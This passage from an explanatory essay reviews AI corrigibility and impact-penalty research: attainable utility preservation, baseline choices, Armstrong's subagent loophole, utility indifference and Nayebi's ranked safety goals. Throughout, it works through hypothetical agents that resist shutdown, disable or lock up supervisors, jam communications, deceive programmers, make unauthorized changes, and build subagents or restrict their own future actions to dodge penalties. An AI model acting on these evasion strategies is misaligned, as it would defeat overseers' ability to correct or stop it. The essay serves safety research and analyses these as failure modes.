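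It is unclear whether lost options can stand in for the value of a life without such help from the designers. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, thought that lost options could at least distinguish a car hitting a pedestrian from a car startling a pigeon, because the death removes more options. In the comments, Koen Holtman asked about a machine that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that adjusting a few constants would match how people value them. Turner replied that he mainly wanted impact penalties to prevent catastrophic power-seeking, and accepted that handling other side effects would require extra information about values. Krakovna also thought it unlikely that the methods could manage without such information.

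A cruder measure of impact can even favour the more harmful action. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste. It chooses the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce a greater mass of harmless waste.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, depart further from AUP by measuring other agents' prospects instead of the acting agent's own. In their main design, an agent that finishes its task receives a share of the rewards that others can expect to earn afterwards. A dead supervisor can earn nothing, so killing one counts against the agent even if that supervisor would never have touched the switch. A variant deducts reward for worsening others' prospects but gives no credit for improving them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that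 the best plan under this variant might still do harm and offset it with just enough good.

### Doing nothing as the standard of comparison

The baseline determines which harms count as the agent's doing. Full AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The plain inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the beginning, and the starting-state baseline compares it with how it was at the start.

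A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for ordinary changes, even those it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry human eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt. Eating is irreversible, so agents with this baseline and a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the sushi off the belt before the human could eat it. They could have reached their goal in the same number of steps without touching the sushi.

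The factory version is worse because the robot does better by locking the supervisor in the control room. When the supervisor goes home at the end of a shift, nobody can stop the robot, so its auxiliary reward for staying on rises from 0.7 to 1. With λ at 1, letting the supervisor leave is worth 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, and keeping them there is worth 0.70.

The inaction baseline avoids this, since the supervisor would have gone home anyway. But it encourages an agent to undo its own work. In the Offset level, the vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent keeps being penalized for departing from the baseline as long as the vase is intact. The agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, so it doesn't encourage the agent to undo it.

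Neither form of inaction baseline penalizes an omission. In the discussion of her post, Krakovna said that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. If the factory supervisor has a heart attack that the robot did nothing to cause, the robot gets no penalty for continuing its job. If it calls a medic, its auxiliary reward for staying on falls from 1 to 0.7, because the supervisor will be able to intervene again, and its auxiliary reward for a healthy supervisor rises from 0 to 0.7. The changes add up to 1 and the scale is also 1, so the penalty for saving the supervisor's life is the full λ. In Offset, the vase was worth rescuing only because the task rewarded the rescue.

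Under the stepwise baseline, even harm that the agent set in motion can count as an omission. In Krakovna's example, a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The forecast made when the car accelerates includes the collision, so the car is penalized then, whether or not it brakes later. Once it is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the car receives no further penalty for driving on and would probably be penalized for stopping. Similarly, a factory robot that has opened a valve is penalized for the fumes at that moment and has no further reason to close the valve before the fumes reach the control room.

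Krakovna preferred to return to the plain inaction baseline, which would give the car a reason to brake, and to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done so that it doesn't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. The agent would then regain the 30 points from lost oversight through the task reward. Turner pointed out in the same discussion that comparing each action with the current state has a similar fault. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

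In some jobs, doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a motorway crashes if its driver stops steering. Lindner and colleagues regard designing a safe baseline for such tasks as an open problem. Turner suggested comparing the agent with a simpler policy that behaves normally, such as one that stays on the road. For the factory robot, that policy might call a medic when someone collapses, and a robot that failed to call one would be penalized. But its designers would first have to decide what normal behaviour includes.

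### The Game of Life experiments of 2020

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended AUP from levels with dozens of states to levels with billions. They used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but not for leaving green patterns alone. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns.

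Random rewards over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn. The team instead trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without AUP | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
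| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A single, nearly meaningless auxiliary reward worked surprisingly well, and the team could not fully explain why. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than one. An agent penalized for every changed cell disturbed fewer green patterns than the AUP agent on two of the tasks, but it earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. As λ increased, the AUP agent became more cautious and then stopped moving at all.

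These results are indirect evidence about whether AUP would protect an overseer. They show that AUP can reduce damage its designers never described, in a world with too many possibilities for anyone to list. But even the best result left more than a quarter of the side effects. That may be tolerable when the damage is to green cells, but not when it is to a supervisor in a room full of fumes. The paper warns developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

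### AUP and language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, AUP appeared mostly as a component of other designs or a point of comparison for them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of the penalty in one layer of its ranked utilities. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to supervising AI agents and adjust its weight, λ, during use because the original method had no principled way to set it.

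Work on side effects has turned to language models that operate software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects during evaluation, for example by having another model imitate the tools so that a risky action does no damage. Other systems block dangerous tool calls from outside the model while it runs. Unlike AUP, neither approach changes what the agent is trying to maximize.

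Side effects remain common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorized in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was only slightly lower, at 12.8 per cent, in runs that achieved the user's goal. Unauthorized changes were most common when instructions were ambiguous, but they also occurred in 8.4 per cent of runs in which the instructions were clear and the task contained a hidden trap. These are errors in office work, with no overseer to disable, and the benchmark doesn't show whether an AUP penalty would have reduced them.

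*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns agents that learn to care for someone weaker, points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. Under AUP, a harm that leaves those options unchanged carries no penalty, even if it comes from a second machine that the agent has built. The paper proposes the opposite order of priority, first limiting harm to the other party and then using the agent's objective to choose among the remaining actions.

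## How a subagent can escape the AUP penalty

An AUP penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a second machine may be able to do things that the agent would be penalized for doing directly. Armstrong, who devised the 2010 indifference method, explained this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) and showed how an agent could build such a machine, a subagent, without being penalized for building it.

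### Two buttons and a box of parts

Armstrong's agent is a robot on a grid. It earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The penalty is based on the agent's only auxiliary reward, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The red button does nothing else, and stands for whatever power the designers don't want the agent to gain. The agent can assemble three loose parts just to its west into a subagent with the same abilities.

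A reward that arrives n turns from now is worth γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent starts 8 turns from the red button, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is γ⁸. AUP penalizes changes in this number, which is calculated as if the agent set off for the red button. The agent never does, and the loophole depends on this difference between what the agent could do and what it does.

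### Building the subagent without a penalty

Under a stepwise baseline, an agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing. An agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing forever can therefore incur a penalty only while building it, whatever the subagent does.

In the simplest case, the agent programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever the agent wants. While the subagent is idle, the agent's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, which takes as long as before. The agent's attainable utility hasn't changed, so there is no penalty.

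Armstrong also gave a more general program. On its first turn, the subagent checks whether the agent has started to pursue an auxiliary reward. If so, the subagent dismantles itself and leaves everything as it was. Otherwise, it acts freely. AUP calculates each auxiliary value on the assumption that the agent pursues that reward from then on, and in every such calculation the subagent dismantles itself. Building it therefore scores the same as doing nothing, however many auxiliary rewards the designers use.

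The agent must finalize the subagent's program first, then make it hard to change, and attach the legs last. If the agent could still reprogram the finished subagent, it could use the subagent to reach the red button, which would change the agent's attainable utility. Armstrong thought this step-by-step assembly was the part of his argument most open to criticism. He had examples in which an agent could manage it, but no proof that an agent always could.

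His earlier post *Appendix* (2020) shows what an agent could gain. The blue button is at the end of a very long corridor, and alcoves along the way contain squares that permanently give a robot the power to teleport. Only a robot that can teleport can reach the red button. Without a subagent, a heavy penalty works as intended, and the agent zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest such square. If it has the parts, the agent instead builds a subagent and stops. The subagent walks into an alcove, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button. The agent does better this way if walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

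### Longer forecasts and the whole-episode baseline

The full version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 is harder to get around, because it forecasts each action's effects over a longer wait. Turner said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the forecasts ran to the end of each level, which lasted 15 or 20 steps.

A subagent can exploit a forecast if it can tell the forecast from reality. It behaves well as long as the agent follows the policy that the forecast assumes, and acts freely once the agent does something else. But if the forecast assumes that the agent does nothing, and the agent does nothing, the subagent can't tell the two apart. Armstrong concluded that from the moment the subagent exists, the penalty works like one with a plain inaction baseline, which covers the whole episode. In his gridworld, this baseline keeps the agent's target at γ⁸. How much the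 subagent can do then depends on which changes carry a penalty.

#### Penalties on gaining power

The short corridor to the blue button takes 9 turns and passes near the red button, while a winding one takes 28 turns and stays farther from it. If the penalty is heavy and counts only gains, the agent has to stay at least 8 squares from the red button and take the long route. A subagent can take the short one. When the subagent passes the red button, the agent is still 8 turns away from it, so the agent's attainable utility is still γ⁸.

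If γ is 0.99, for example, the long route is worth about 0.75. Building the subagent in 10 turns and sending it down the short corridor is worth about 0.83. The subagent is the better option if building it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The agent has to give up control of the subagent to escape the penalty. If the agent could shout "go south" as the subagent passed the red button, and the subagent would obey, the button would be one turn away and the penalty would apply.

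The penalty still places some limits on the subagent. Suppose the red button fills the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. The agent could then collect the auxiliary reward by waiting for the subagent to arrive, so its attainable utility would rise from γ⁷ to 1 as the subagent approached. To avoid this, the subagent would have to go the long way round. Armstrong describes the general effect as a weaker rule: the agent must not become able to obtain the auxiliary reward, but the subagent only has to avoid obtaining it.

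#### Penalties on losing power, and on both

A penalty on losses is much harder to escape. In a second layout, the agent starts 15 turns from the red button and has the only pair of legs. If it gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the button, and its attainable utility falls from γ¹⁵ to 0. Sending the subagent to the button doesn't help for long, because the button gives its reward only once. The agent can avoid the penalty by keeping the subagent obedient, because it could then order the subagent onto the button, even though it never does.

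Full AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in the agent's attainable utility, so the agent needs just enough control over the subagent to keep that utility from falling without raising it. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. The balance is difficult to strike with many auxiliary rewards, but he argues that an intelligent subagent could manage it, and that it would only have to bring the penalty below what useful work would otherwise incur.

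*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sums up whether a subagent neutralizes each kind of penalty:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline | Whole-episode baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What happens, regardless of the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong also compared AUP with relative reachability and his own older idea, "twenty billion questions", under the whole-episode baseline. Twenty billion questions penalizes an AI for changing any of a vast number of facts about the world. An agent could build a subagent under either of these other two methods, but the penalty would still work. Under AUP, it could probably build a subagent, which would mostly neutralize the penalty.

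This is a problem for overseers because Turner and colleagues penalized gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown, and those are the penalties a subagent defeats most easily.

### A machine that replaces the supervisor

In the factory example, the finished task is worth 1, and the robot has an auxiliary reward for staying on. It can attain only 0.7 by waiting, because the supervisor may stop it. With λ at 1, option B is worth 1.02 − 0.43 = 0.59. The ordinary route is worth 0.70, so the robot takes that instead.

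Now suppose the robot can build a separate machine that releases the fumes, finishes the job by the faster process, and switches the robot off with probability 0.3. The robot's chance of staying on is still 0.7, so it incurs no penalty. It also loses nothing if the machine switches it off, because the machine does the job. The plan recovers the whole gain from lost oversight. It is worth 1.02 minus whatever the robot gives up to build the machine, so it beats the ordinary route if the robot gives up less than 0.32.

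Under the whole-episode baseline, the designers can still protect the supervisor's health with the second auxiliary reward from the earlier example, which equals 1 if the robot is running and the supervisor is well. A lasting injury lowers what the robot can attain on this reward from 0.7 to 0, and the machine can't make up for the loss. The scaled change is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, so a λ above 0.64 blocks the plan even if building the machine is free. But if the machine locks the supervisor in a storeroom unharmed, both auxiliary values stay at 0.7 and the robot incurs no penalty. Under a stepwise baseline without a long forecast, even the poisoning incurs no penalty if the machine waits until the robot is doing nothing.

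### Evading the penalty without a subagent

Armstrong saw the subagent as one example of a wider problem. Because an AUP penalty depends on what the agent could do later, he wrote, "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". If his gridworld agent could lock its steering so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor itself and pass the red button without being able to reach it. In a later comment he compared this to Odysseus and the sirens.

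The factory robot could do the same with a timer instead of a second machine. Suppose one switch releases the fumes and also arms a tamper-proof timer, which has a 0.3 chance of shutting the robot down once the job is finished. The robot's chance of staying on is still 0.7, and the job is worth 1.02. The fumes hurt the supervisor just as badly.

The designers could try to fix this by including the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but they would then need to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the short corridor would serve the agent equally well, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. A subagent whose program only lets it go straight ahead is hardly different from the boulder.

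A commenter on the post framed the difficulty as a question of responsibility, asking who is to blame if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and the commenter expected a robust penalty to need similarly detailed rules about the environment. The commenter also considered removing the comparison with inaction, but thought the agent might then try to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. Turner called responsibility a red herring and thought a simple measure could still work.

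### Turner's revised penalty

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Later in February 2020 he proposed a new version of AUP for very capable agents. An agent usually gains power in order to achieve its own goal, he reasoned, so the penalty should measure its ability to achieve that goal. He made four changes:

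- The agent's task reward, R, becomes the only auxiliary reward.
- The penalty ignores reward that the agent earns immediately and counts only what it could earn afterwards.
- Only increases count, so the agent can use up an opportunity without a penalty.
- The scale is now the amount the agent would lose by waiting one turn, instead of the total it could achieve after waiting.

Write V(a) for the most R the agent could expect to earn after taking action a, and V(∅) for the same amount after doing nothing. V(s) is the most it could earn from its present state, and Q(s, ∅) is the most it could earn if it waited for one turn first. The penalty is then:

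λ × max(V(a) − V(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Turner supported the first change with a bound. The agent maximizes R minus a penalty that is never negative, so its penalized reward can never exceed the R it could earn. If the designers keep its ability to earn R low, they also limit how much penalized reward it can get. Building a machine to hold some unrelated auxiliary value steady no longer helps the agent, because the machine would now have to hold down the agent's ability to earn R, which would also keep it from its goal.

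He changed the scale because he thought a powerful agent's last gains were the most dangerous. An agent might go from 50 to 90 per cent of its maximum by being useful, but going from 90 to 99 per cent might require taking power from people. The old scale would penalise that last change only slightly because it is small. With the new scale, a step on the agent's best plan has a penalty of about λ if it brings no immediate reward, however small the change. In the factory, this would stop the penalty from fading as the supervisor became less likely to intervene.

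Turner tried the formula on one gridworld, the Correction level with the off-switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas an earlier version had done so at any λ up to 1.

### Whether the revision answers Armstrong

Turner's proposal closes the loophole in which a machine holds an unrelated reward steady, but another remains. Turner credited Ofer with pointing it out first, and published Armstrong's account of it with the proposal. Doing nothing still carries no penalty, so the agent only has to avoid a penalty while it builds a subagent. Suppose that building the subagent takes 10 turns and is close to the best way of earning R. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and then to maximize R. If construction finishes a turn late, the subagent starts maximizing R at once. On any turn, the agent can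 then expect the same reward whether it keeps building or pauses, which makes the difference V(a) − V(∅) and the penalty both zero.

Armstrong added that the underlying fault was still the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. Turner replied, "I basically agree." He had fixed earlier versions of AUP by changing design choices and thought he might do so again, but he accepted that this problem had persisted through all his other changes, which was some evidence that it was harder. Armstrong was more pessimistic. He was surprised that half of AUP had survived his attack, and he hoped it could work for a superintelligence but expected it wouldn't.

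Other researchers objected to the revision itself. Rohin Shah doubted that an agent could pursue a goal over time without becoming better able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose the job if production capacity goes up. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy another factory or make the workers stay longer. Turner thought these were good questions and left them for later work.

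Krakovna argued that the new penalty would lead the agent either to do nothing or to pursue its reward without restraint, depending on λ. She also pointed out that the penalty no longer covered ordinary side effects. Suppose an AI is designing viruses, and one escapes and causes a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't make the AI better at designing viruses, the AI incurs no penalty for the escape, though it would incur one for reading biology textbooks. Similarly, if the factory supervisor would never have intervened, the robot incurs a penalty for the poisoning only if it makes the robot better at its task, and the designers have given up the auxiliary reward that would have reflected the injury.

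When Turner finished this series of posts, he put the chance of a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe at 25 per cent. By September 2021 he doubted that there was any clean way to prevent power-seeking within utility maximization, as he told AXRP. He thought AUP could help with off-switches in fairly narrow settings, but advised against calling a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible. He also noted that impact penalties don't settle whether training produces an agent that pursues the goal its designers wrote down. The revised penalty depends on this, because if the agent's real goal isn't R, its ability to earn R may be a poor measure of its power.

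*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies much less on AUP. It ranks deference to people and access to the off-switch above its AUP layer, so the penalty is not the main protection for the switch.

### Subagents under utility indifference

An indifferent agent can also end up with subagents that nobody can stop, but for a different reason. Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper implies that the agent won't give up any value to make them obey a shutdown command. If an obedient machine would lower the value of the factory robot's job by 0.1 on the original scale of 100, the robot builds a disobedient one. If obedience wouldn't lower the value, the robot has no reason to leave it out. An AUP agent, by contrast, can gain by giving up control of its subagent, and may build one that is worse at the task than the agent itself.

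Indifference also removes one reason to build obedient subagents. Soares and colleagues mention that an agent might work harder to make a subagent corrigible because this reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. An indifferent agent doesn't care whether they press it, so it has no reason to reassure them.

The designers could add a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues rejected this idea in 2015 because a capable agent would look for unusual ways around whatever definition the penalty used. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. Armstrong's boulder example suggests that the penalty's definition would be hard to write.

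Combining the two designs would at least leave the agent with less to gain from evading the penalty. If the factory robot had both the compensating term and an AUP penalty, the ordinary route would be worth 1, and the plan with the separate machine would be worth 1.02 minus the utility the robot gave up to build it. The robot would gain at most 0.02 by evading the penalty, instead of 0.32, so the machine wouldn't be worth building if it lowered the robot's utility by more than 0.02.

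## Penalties for disabling the overseer

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone tasked with finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points only for destroying missiles, so when the operator kept refusing strikes, it killed the operator. After its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

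None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* (2023). Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson also denied the service had run such a simulation. The story is not evidence of how AI systems behave, but it illustrates what can go wrong when designers penalize one named harm.

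The factory robot has the same loophole. If its designers deduct 1,000 points for injuring the supervisor, options M and B score far below the ordinary route's 70, but jamming the radio scores 99.5. The penalty prevents the injury, but the robot still gains 29.5 points by silencing the supervisor.

The attacks in Hamilton's story also make sense only if the drone may strike when it hears nothing from its operator. The War Zone asked whether the drone needed a human's approval before each strike. If it did, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it with no permission to fire and no way to earn points.

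### Searching for what the penalty leaves out

Soares and colleagues' objection to penalizing unstoppable subagents applies to any penalty on a specific behaviour. Their main example is deception. An agent has the goal U but knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, U*. The programmers would correct the agent if they found out, so it gains by making them think the two goals are the same. If they penalize deception, the agent still gains by influencing their beliefs in ways the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought that building an agent that searches for such ways was already a mistake, "even if the search is expected to fail".

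A designer can answer part of this objection by penalizing the loss of oversight itself, whatever causes it. Suppose the robot loses P points if the supervisor loses the ability to intervene:

| Action | Value before the penalty | P needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route | 70 | – |
| Option M | 99 | above 29 |
| Jamming the radio | 99.5 | above 29.5 |
| Option B | 102 | above 32 |

A penalty above 32 blocks all three options, including B, which directly helps with the task. It would also cover a locked door or any other method the designers hadn't thought of, as long as the robot measures the supervisor's ability accurately.

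The penalty also has to cover partial losses. If it applied only to a complete loss, the robot could, without penalty, damage the radio so that only one signal in ten got through. The chance of a stop would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, and the ordinary route would be worth 97. If the full penalty of 33 were instead scaled to the share of ability lost, the robot would lose 29.7 points for the damage. The route would then be worth 67.3, less than the 70 it is worth with the radio intact.

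A fixed penalty also works only if the task can't become too valuable. If every value in the example were ten times larger, option B would gain 320 points and a penalty of 33 would not change the robot's choice. The robot can also still lie to a supervisor who is able to press the button. If the lie ensures that the supervisor never wants to press it, the robot gains 30 points without incurring the penalty.

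Adding the compensating term from utility indifference would lower the penalty needed to block option B from just over 32 to just over 2.

Penalties used in training may also change what an agent wants. Clark describes an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance may produce a stably corrigible agent. Such an agent wouldn't look for gaps in a penalty because it wouldn't want to avoid shutdown. Clark considers this a serious reply and thinks the danger remains only if the training fails to carry over to new situations. Hamilton's imaginary drone is an example of this failure, since it learned to spare the operator but not to accept the operator's decisions.

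### Nayebi's five ranked goals

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a broader set of penalties in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He first proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent earns nothing after shutdown, it can rewrite its own reward to exceed anything it could earn without tampering, and some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward. An agent that maximizes its reward will then resist shutdown and rewrite the reward, and it will go through a catastrophe if that leads to a large enough reward.

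Nayebi's alternative has five goals in a strict order of priority. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like dictionary order, where two words' second letters matter only if their first letters are the same.

The goals apply to a one-round game. The agent has an action in mind and can send the human a message about it. It can then carry out the action without permission, wait for the human's reply, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human replies ON to approve the action or OFF to shut the agent down. Each may see only part of the situation.

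| Goal | Score | Weight in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch-access preservation | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 for the largest change | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent states is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 for no change in a set of auxiliary measures, down to −1 for the largest average change | 5 |
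| Task | The ordinary reward, between −B and B | 1 (with B = 1) |

The low-impact goal adapts AUP, the penalty on changes in what an agent could achieve, to an agent that can't see everything. It compares the values the agent expects, given its beliefs, with those it would expect after doing nothing. In the July 2025 version, "doing nothing" meant the world stayed exactly as it was, so a supervisor who went home at the end of a shift could have counted as the agent's impact. In the 2026 version, the rest of the world keeps changing while the agent does nothing.

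#### Why the task can't outweigh deference

The agent adds up the five scores after multiplying each by its weight. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights, in order of priority, Nayebi requires:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c

Here c is the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If there are two auxiliary measures, each 0 or 1, and the agent is certain of the results of its actions, c is 0.5. The illustrative weights then meet all three conditions, since 10 is more than 9.5, 6 is more than 3.5 and 5 is more than 4.

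The proof compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of acting without permission:

| | Deference | Switch access | Truthfulness | Low impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, and everything else goes badly | 10 | 0 | −6 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| Acts without permission, and everything else goes well | −10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Waiting scores 1 point higher even in this extreme case. The same kind of comparison shows that a truthful message scores at least 5 points higher than a lie, and that having no impact scores at least 0.5 points higher than having the smallest impact.

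These results depend on the limit on the task reward. If one job could be worth 100 on the same scale, acting without permission would be worth up to 96, while waiting for a supervisor who then refused would be worth about 16.

#### The one-round theorem

Under Nayebi's Theorem 1, every optimal agent whose weights meet the three conditions waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the off-switch as likely to work as before, never lies, and minimizes its measured impact. It maximizes its task reward only within those limits. The theorem leaves out the 2015 requirement about subagents, which doesn't arise in a single round.

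The agent defers because waiting scores higher, whatever it believes about the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that the design therefore doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, by contrast, defers because it can learn about its own goal from the human's decision. Clark points out that if such a robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to continue.

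The conditions barely constrain α₂, the weight on switch access, beyond fixing its place in the order. Nayebi's proof assumes that an agent that waits hasn't disabled the switch, but a human might approve an action that damages it. With the illustrative weights, an agent would lose 7 points by destroying the switch, more than it could gain from any task. It would lose only 0.7 points by making the switch 10 per cent less reliable, and it could accept that loss for a better result on its task unless the low-impact goal also penalised the damage.

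Very small impacts cause a similar difficulty. If the smallest possible penalty is 0.001 instead of 0.5, α₄ has to be more than 2,000 times the task's weight. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a minimum size, or ignoring impacts below a threshold. Rounding up could discourage useful work that changes anything, while a threshold could let an agent gradually reduce its overseer's control through impacts that each fall below it.

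### Errors in the scores and in planning

A real agent would have to learn the five scores from data, and it might not find the best plan. Theorem 2 limits how often it would then act without permission, lie or have more than the minimum impact. Call the largest error in the learned total score e, and the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one d. The probability of a failure is at most:

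(d + 4e) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The three Δs are the winning margins from the comparisons above. With the illustrative weights they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the second bracket equals 3.2. If d and e are both 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 16 per cent. An error of 0.01 is already small, since the total score can range from −29 to 17. Multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the errors in the scores.

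The paper's abstract describes the errors using mean-squared error, a kind of average, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, which is much harder to check. A learned measure of the supervisor's access could be accurate on thousands of ordinary shifts and wrong on the one night when the robot could disable that access.

If the overseer is also vigilant and shutting down does no harm on average, the human benefits as long as the combined error, d + 4e, is small enough. In the illustration, if the task is worth 0.5 on average when nothing fails, the combined error must be no more than about 0.10.

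In the July 2025 version, Nayebi called the design "implementable" and suggested existing signals for each goal, such as factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness. In the 2026 version, he said the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and left methods of learning the scores to later research.

### Agents that act many times

Theorem 3 extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents. Each margin must now exceed

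2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where γ is the discount factor. The illustrative weights add up to 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so the theorem applies only if γ is below about 0.009. Nayebi's appendix says that better weights would allow a γ of up to one third, and that designers of more patient agents could cap the rewards. The limit is in fact lower. The smallest margin can't exceed α₄, and the four safety weights always add up to more than 4α₄, so γ must be below one ninth. Turner and colleagues gave their gridworld agents a discount factor of 0.996.

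Rewarding a patient agent for deference can give it a reason to remove its supervisor. The factory robot earns 16 points a round for waiting and telling the truth. Suppose these points stop when someone shuts it down, which happens with probability 0.3 each round, and γ is 0.99. Its expected total from its safety goals is then about 52 points. If it attacks the supervisor without permission, it scores −29 at worst in that round. But if it can then keep earning 16 points a round by asking for permission when nobody is there to refuse, its expected total is more than 1,500.

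A reader of Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised a different objection. The reader argued that an agent with strictly ranked goals would in practice consider only the first, because it would rarely predict that two plans would do exactly equally well on that goal. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals test only a single step. Waiting satisfies deference in the current round whatever happens later, so the agent can go on to consider its other goals. An agent that scored its safety goals this way wouldn't attack the supervisor for future points. The reader accepted the formal argument but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that was this short-sighted. The reply also doesn't describe the agent in Theorem 3, which adds up all five scores over future rounds.

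The limit on the chance of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds because it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. If γ is 0.05, that factor is 421 for three rounds and 168,421 for five. Nayebi correctly describes the failure probability as rising in proportion to the errors, but over many rounds the errors would have to be extremely small for the limit to be below 1.

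He also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and rises faster when the agent takes riskier actions. If the agent avoids the failures described above, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For a nearly complete loss of control, this limit is about 61 per cent for one round and 95 per cent for ten. The loss therefore isn't certain, but the limit is too high to give an overseer much reassurance.

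The theorem assumes that any agent the original agent creates inherits all five goals unchanged. This assumption rules out Armstrong's subagent, but designers would still have to recognize every machine or program that counted as a new agent.

### What an audit can't settle

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. So if someone tampers with an agent and overwrites its goals, an inspector has no algorithm that can always tell whether the agent is still safe.

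The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. For any program, Nayebi imagines an agent that runs it, does nothing else while the program is running, and takes a forbidden action if the program stops. An inspector that could tell whether any given agent will ever take a forbidden action could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

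This doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that an inspector can efficiently check behaviour over a limited number of steps without revealing the agent's code or users' data. He recommends repeating such checks. A check of 1,000 steps would miss a factory robot whose altered program releases the fumes at step 1,001, so someone would need to check again before then.

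### A working switch with nobody to press it

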